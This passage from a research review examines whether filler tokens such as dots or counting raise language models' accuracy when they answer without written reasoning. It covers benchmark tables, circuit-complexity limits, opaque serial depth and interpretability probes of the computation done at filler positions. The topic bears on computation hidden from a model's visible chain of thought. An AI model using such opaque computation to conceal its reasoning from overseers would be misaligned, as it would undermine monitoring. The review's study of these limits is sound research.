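| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
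| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |

\* Models for which Baherwani and colleagues couldn't supply the start of the answer.

None of the seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2, clearly gained from filler on arithmetic, but several did on multiplication. The difference between tasks can be even larger. DeepSeek V3 gained little from filler in Greenblatt's tests, but in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), filler raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

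The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is by far the largest in the table and the least reliable. Some models did not follow the instruction to answer immediately and wrote out their reasoning, particularly on hard problems. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, which left too many easy problems in the sample and raised the score. For Opus 4.5, they could prevent the written reasoning by supplying the word "Answer:" after the filler, but Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this. When asked to write a count before answering, Opus 4.6 produced reasoning in about 90% of its outputs.

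The published error margins allow a rough estimate of how many outputs were left. For most models they equal one standard error on 1,000 problems. By the same formula, the 91.7% for Opus 4.6 rests on about 80 problems and its baseline on about 400. Opus 4.5 shows how much discarding outputs can distort a score. It scored 57.0% with "Answer:" supplied. Without it, the model wrote reasoning in 61% of its outputs and scored 67.4% on the rest, so discarding the outputs with reasoning would have nearly doubled the apparent gain. Opus 4.6 may well benefit from filler, but the size of the benefit is unknown. The maximum improvement of 13 points given in the paper's abstract excludes this result.

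Moving the filler provides a check on the Opus 4.5 result. When Baherwani and colleagues repeated the word "pause" many times after a multiplication problem, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.7%. When the same words came before the problem, accuracy was 73.4%, and on arithmetic it fell slightly below the baseline. A longer or stranger prompt alone therefore doesn't produce the gain. The difference between the two positions is expected if the filler lets the model do extra computation on the problem, because a model that reads left to right can't work on a question it hasn't reached.

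Opus 4.5 did about as well when it wrote the filler itself, scoring 82.0% on multiplication. Having to write the filler evidently doesn't hinder this model much, though it may have handicapped LaMDA in 2022.

### Which filler, and with which prompt

Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, digits of pi, animal names and random tokens. Almost all helped Opus 4.5 to some degree, and counting helped most. Random tokens raised its accuracy on arithmetic but not on multiplication.

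Qwen3 235B was much more sensitive to the choice of filler and prompt. Filler made of random numbers or the digits of pi lowered its multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no exemplars but raised it when the prompt had ten. The fillers that helped most without exemplars tended to do worst with them. Counting did not help with ten exemplars, although some other fillers did. A test with one filler and one prompt can therefore miss a gain that the same model shows under slightly different conditions.

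Filler can also disrupt the format of the answer. A locally run copy of Qwen3.5 397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler, but close to zero with a list of animals, fruits or colours as filler, because it produced very long outputs instead of short answers. The near-zero scores reflect a failure to follow the answer format more than an inability to multiply, and smaller losses in other tests may have a similar cause.

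The same local copy of Qwen3.5 got 0.9% on arithmetic, and no filler changed that. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that a model needs some minimum ability at a task before filler can help. This is plausible, and Greenblatt's weakest models didn't gain either. But the evidence from Qwen3.5 is weak, because the version they used through an online service scored 18.9% on the same problems. On multiplication, the local copy went from 0.0% without exemplars to 90.6% with ten, so a score of zero didn't mean it couldn't multiply.

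### A broader test with no overall effect

*Think Fast*, a June 2026 study of what models can do without written reasoning, found that counting fillers had no overall effect and that repeating the question gave modest gains. Its tasks probably explain much of the difference from the results above. They include visual puzzles, chains of look-ups, causal reasoning and questions about what a character in a story believes, as well as arithmetic. An average over such varied tasks can hide a gain on a few of them, and the results for DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro show that a gain on one task can come with no gain, or a loss, on another.

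The choice of filler and models may matter too. Counting works particularly well as filler for Claude models, and averaging their results with those of models like GPT-4o or Qwen3 235B would dilute the gains. The advantage of repeating the question agrees with Greenblatt's finding that repetition helps a wider range of models. The studies are compatible if filler helps some recent models on some tasks, mostly calculation, and does little elsewhere.

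### Newer models

In an April 2026 risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said it believed the model benefits from filler "to a limited extent", as other recent Claude models do. It gave no score for this benefit.

The available evidence on GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, concerns its accuracy when it must answer at once, without reasoning. This is measured as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to *Think Fast* on 37 of its benchmarks, estimates a horizon in line with the UK AI Security Institute's earlier figure of 30 minutes for maths alone. The *Think Fast* team's median forecast had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

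That jump, from 7 minutes to 30, is a factor of more than four, which is much larger than any gain from filler. Greenblatt estimates that repeating the question lengthens a model's time horizon by a factor of about 1.3, and filler's maximum gain is the same in the strongest models. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but recent models' no-reasoning accuracy seems to come far more from what they can do in a single forward pass than from extra tokens.

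Filler is also harder to test on models that already solve nearly every problem. GPT-6 Astra scores at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems without filler, among the outputs they kept. These models have almost no room to improve on problems where Opus 4.5 had plenty.

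## What a model can compute over filler tokens

Language models are transformers, neural networks that compute an internal state at each layer for every input token. Attention lets each position use the states of earlier positions from the layer below. The states computed at a dot can therefore contain information about the problem, even though the dot itself contains none.

### How a dot helps, and how a written step helps

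Suppose the question is "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", with a few dots between it and the word "Answer:". In the lower layers, the model can attend to "tungsten" at one dot and retrieve 74, and attend to "carbon" at another and retrieve 6. In a higher layer, at the position that produces the answer, it can attend to both dots and add the two numbers. Without the dots, the model can do this work only at the positions of the question and "Answer:".

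If the model writes out a step, such as "tungsten is 74", the number becomes a token that the next forward pass takes in at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again to work on that result. With filler, a value computed at a dot's position in layer 40 is available to later positions only in the layers after 40, so a sequence of calculations that depend on each other can't use more layers than the model has. This is true even if the model writes the dots itself, because a dot is the same token whatever the model has worked out. Filler therefore lets the model do more calculations in parallel, while a chain of thought also lets it do more in series.

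Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit as the length of the longest sequence of elementary operations between the input tokens and the next token. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, this length is at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. By this formula, adding 300 filler tokens to a 100-token prompt raises the limit from about 11,455 to 11,495, an increase of less than half a percent. If the model writes out an intermediate result, it can use it to start a second sequence of about the same length.

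A single pass hasn't become much deeper over the years either. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that depth has grown slowly across open-weight models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's high accuracy without reasoning is probably due more to what it has learned to do in one pass than to a deeper pass.

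### The limits that theory sets

Complexity theory describes the same limit in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute an output from a string of zeros and ones. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. Depth is the number of rounds in which the gates run, with the gates in each round running in parallel, so the number of rounds stays the same for longer inputs. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1. For example, multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰.

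*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision. The proofs build a small circuit for each layer and join them. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit's depth is fixed too.

Adding a polynomial amount of filler, meaning no more than some power of the question's length *n*, doesn't change this. Suppose simulating the transformer takes a circuit whose size is the cube of the input length. With *n*² dots after the question, the input is roughly *n*² tokens long and the circuit has about *n*⁶ gates. The circuit is much larger, but its size is still a power of *n* and its depth is the same.

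Long enough chains of thought can solve harder problems. One example is tracking the order of five cups through a long list of rearrangements. A model that writes down the new order after each instruction only has to do one easy step at a time. Most researchers believe this problem lies outside TC⁰, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can solve it if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input. With polynomially many steps, an idealised transformer can solve every problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer is still limited to problems in TC⁰. The advantage of long chains depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed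 as unproved in August 2026.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can solve every problem in TC⁰. In their construction, each filler token represents one combination of input positions. The model tests each combination at its own token, then uses attention to count how many passed. Their proof uses a simplified form of attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports that such results hold across several types of attention and model widths.

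This doesn't prove that the filler is necessary, because a transformer without it might already be able to solve everything in TC⁰. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that filler lets a transformer solve more problems, but only for models whose numbers have a fixed number of bits. Without filler, such a model can be simulated by a circuit of limited size, and some problems need a bigger circuit of the same kind. Filler tokens can supply the missing gates and wires. When precision grows with the input, the case that corresponds to TC⁰, they couldn't prove a difference.

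These results give a reason why no amount of filler can replace a chain of thought on every kind of problem. But they concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't imply that a model with dozens of layers must fail at a five-step GSM8K problem.

### A problem that suits dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models on a version of 3SUM, a problem that can be split into parts and solved in parallel. The model receives a list of short rows of digits and must decide whether any three rows add up to zero modulo 10 (keeping only the last digit of each sum). With A = (0, 5), B = (7, 5), C = (2, 2) and D = (1, 3), the answer is true, because B + C + D = (10, 10), which is (0, 0) modulo 10.

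Six dots are enough to check every pair:

| Dot | Pair | Sum modulo 10 | Third input needed | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | (7, 0) | (3, 0) | none |
| 2 | A + C | (2, 7) | (8, 3) | none |
| 3 | A + D | (1, 8) | (9, 2) | none |
| 4 | B + C | (9, 7) | (1, 3) | D |
| 5 | B + D | (8, 8) | (2, 2) | C |
| 6 | C + D | (3, 5) | (7, 5) | B |

At one layer, the model adds a different pair of inputs at each dot. At the next layer, it checks at each dot whether another input completes the sum. At the answer position, it then combines the results from the dots and outputs "True" if there was a match at any of them. No dot's computation depends on another's, so checking all six pairs takes no more layers than checking one. Twelve inputs would need 66 dots, one per pair, but no more layers.

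Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. With six inputs of three digits each, the model could learn the problem with or without dots. With 12 inputs, it reached 100% accuracy with dots but only 66% without them, which is close to guessing, even though the version without dots trained for five times as long. To check whether the dots held useful results, they retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

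This success depended on the training data. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half contained written chains of thought that listed the sums of the pairs, which a model can compute in parallel over dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained a model only on examples with dots, with 14 inputs, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" also tested chains of thought in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as adding the second digits of three inputs only if the first digits add up to zero. Eight of nine models trained this way did no better with dots than the baseline, and the ninth seemed to make little use of them. People usually write reasoning in this form, which may be why the models of 2023 hadn't learned to benefit from filler.

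Many of the clearest gains from filler tokens since Pfau and colleagues' paper have been on arithmetic. They had expected integer addition to be too simple for large models to benefit from filler, and thought natural-language tasks were more promising.

### Training models to use blank tokens

Goyal and colleagues introduced "pause" tokens in 2023 and pretrained a model to process up to 50 of them before responding. London and Kanade credit this work with the first demonstrated gains, on benchmarks that included GSM8K. Adding pause tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

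London and Kanade's experiment used parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The 2022 coin-flip task is the same problem in words. Without pause tokens, a two-layer model fell to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits, while models with one pause token per bit did far better. One likely reason is that a left-to-right model can use the whole question only from the question's last token onward, so each pause token after the question adds another position where it can do so.

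Removing the left-to-right restriction also helped, but less than the pause tokens did. The comparison isn't quite even, because all the models needed extra training targets to learn, and these differed between the conditions. A transformer may also not have learned to solve a problem that it could solve in theory. Parity is in TC⁰, for example, yet LaMDA answered coin-flip questions at chance level without a chain of thought.

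Baherwani and colleagues used imitation and reinforcement learning to try to teach Qwen3 235B to benefit from filler. The model developed strong preferences for some fillers, such as colours and fruits, but showed no benefit that lasted at test time. It is unclear why other recent models benefit without such training.

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added a reserved vocabulary of new tokens to existing models and trained them to write short sequences of these tokens in place of a written chain of thought. The models performed about as well as with written reasoning while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. A reader can't tell these sequences from filler, but unlike identical dots, they let the model record a result in its choice of token and carry it back to the first layer.

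### Intermediate values at the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for the calculations themselves inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose tasks with intermediate values that are easy to name. In the systems of equations, for example, a model has to work through definitions such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 before calculating 3da − 79. The table gives accuracy without and with filler, and the type and amount of filler vary between tasks.

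| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a number (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Last letter of a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The logit lens converts a model's internal state into a ranking of tokens, as if the model were about to output one. When DeepSeek V3 correctly added two numbers it had to recall, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

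Brauer and colleagues also built a decoder that needs no training or correct answers. It passes the top 50 tokens from the logit lens to another language model, which predicts the intermediate values. The better of two such models recovered these values in 82% to 94% of the cases where the original model had answered correctly.

A value can be present at a dot without the model using it, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model does. They ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored states at 100 dots from one run (the donor) into the other. The donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

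In a test with the sum of two facts, copying the donor problem's states at only the 12 filler positions where the first fact was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region. The other 41 positions had little effect. On systems of equations, copying raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 35% of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6%, so it disrupted the calculation more often than it replaced it. The states at the dots influence the answer, but the model doesn't rely on them alone.

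The arrangement of these values also fits the distinction between parallel and serial computation. Brauer and colleagues compared 500 systems of equations under each of three conditions. Without filler, the intermediate values formed one after another up the layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they formed in the same order up the layers but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The filler run looked more like one ordinary forward pass spread over many positions than like step-by-step reasoning. Brauer and colleagues call this a visual comparison on a single task, which doesn't establish that filler and written reasoning use different algorithms.

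DeepSeek V3 gained the most from filler on a task whose steps depend on each other. A chain of this length can fit into one pass through the model's 60 or so layers, since it already solved 31% of these systems without filler. The dots may help by giving it more positions at which to look up and hold the values.

### A gain from filler that can't read the question

Baherwani and colleagues found a gain that this account can't explain. They gave Qwen3 235B four-digit multiplication problems without exemplars. Accuracy was 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting numbers as filler. They then blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so the filler's internal states were the same for every problem. Accuracy was still 60.7%.

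With 1,000 problems, a gain of 3.4 points could be partly chance. But the log-probability, a finer measure than accuracy, also rose by almost the same amount with and without the block. In a separate set of runs with a lower baseline and larger gains, Baherwani and colleagues blocked only the filler's access to the question. Accuracy was 49.5% with this block, 50.4% with unblocked filler and 42.1% without filler.

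If filler tokens can't attend to the question, the model can't have used them to do any of the multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention, or that the answer's new position may matter. The filler could also cue the model to respond differently.

In their other experiments, Qwen3 counted the variables in a piece of code. Filler that listed animals helped a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct answer from the model's internal states, averaged over the filler. At layer 75 of 94, the probes were right 70% of the time with animals and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. The states at the more helpful filler thus contained more information about the answer, though probes can't show whether the model used it.

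Baherwani and colleagues also used activation patching, copying states from the animal filler into runs with Fibonacci numbers. Doing so at any of the tested layers up to layer 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. This is largely expected, because copying states at the very first layer is nearly the same as replacing the numbers with animals. The effect faded in higher layers and was gone by layer 70, which suggests that the information used from the filler had already passed to the rest of the model by then. Copying the states at a single position had no effect, so the recovery depends on many tokens together.

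A rise in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model does computation on the problem at the filler positions. For DeepSeek V3, the transplants provide evidence that it does, but they don't measure how much of the 30-point gain on systems of equations comes from values held at the dots. Blocking attention from the dots to the question on that task would estimate that share directly.

The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.5, whose internal states aren't public. It rests mainly on the finding that filler helps this model far more when it comes after the problem than before it. But Qwen3's filler also came after the problem, and it helped even when blocked from attending to the problem.
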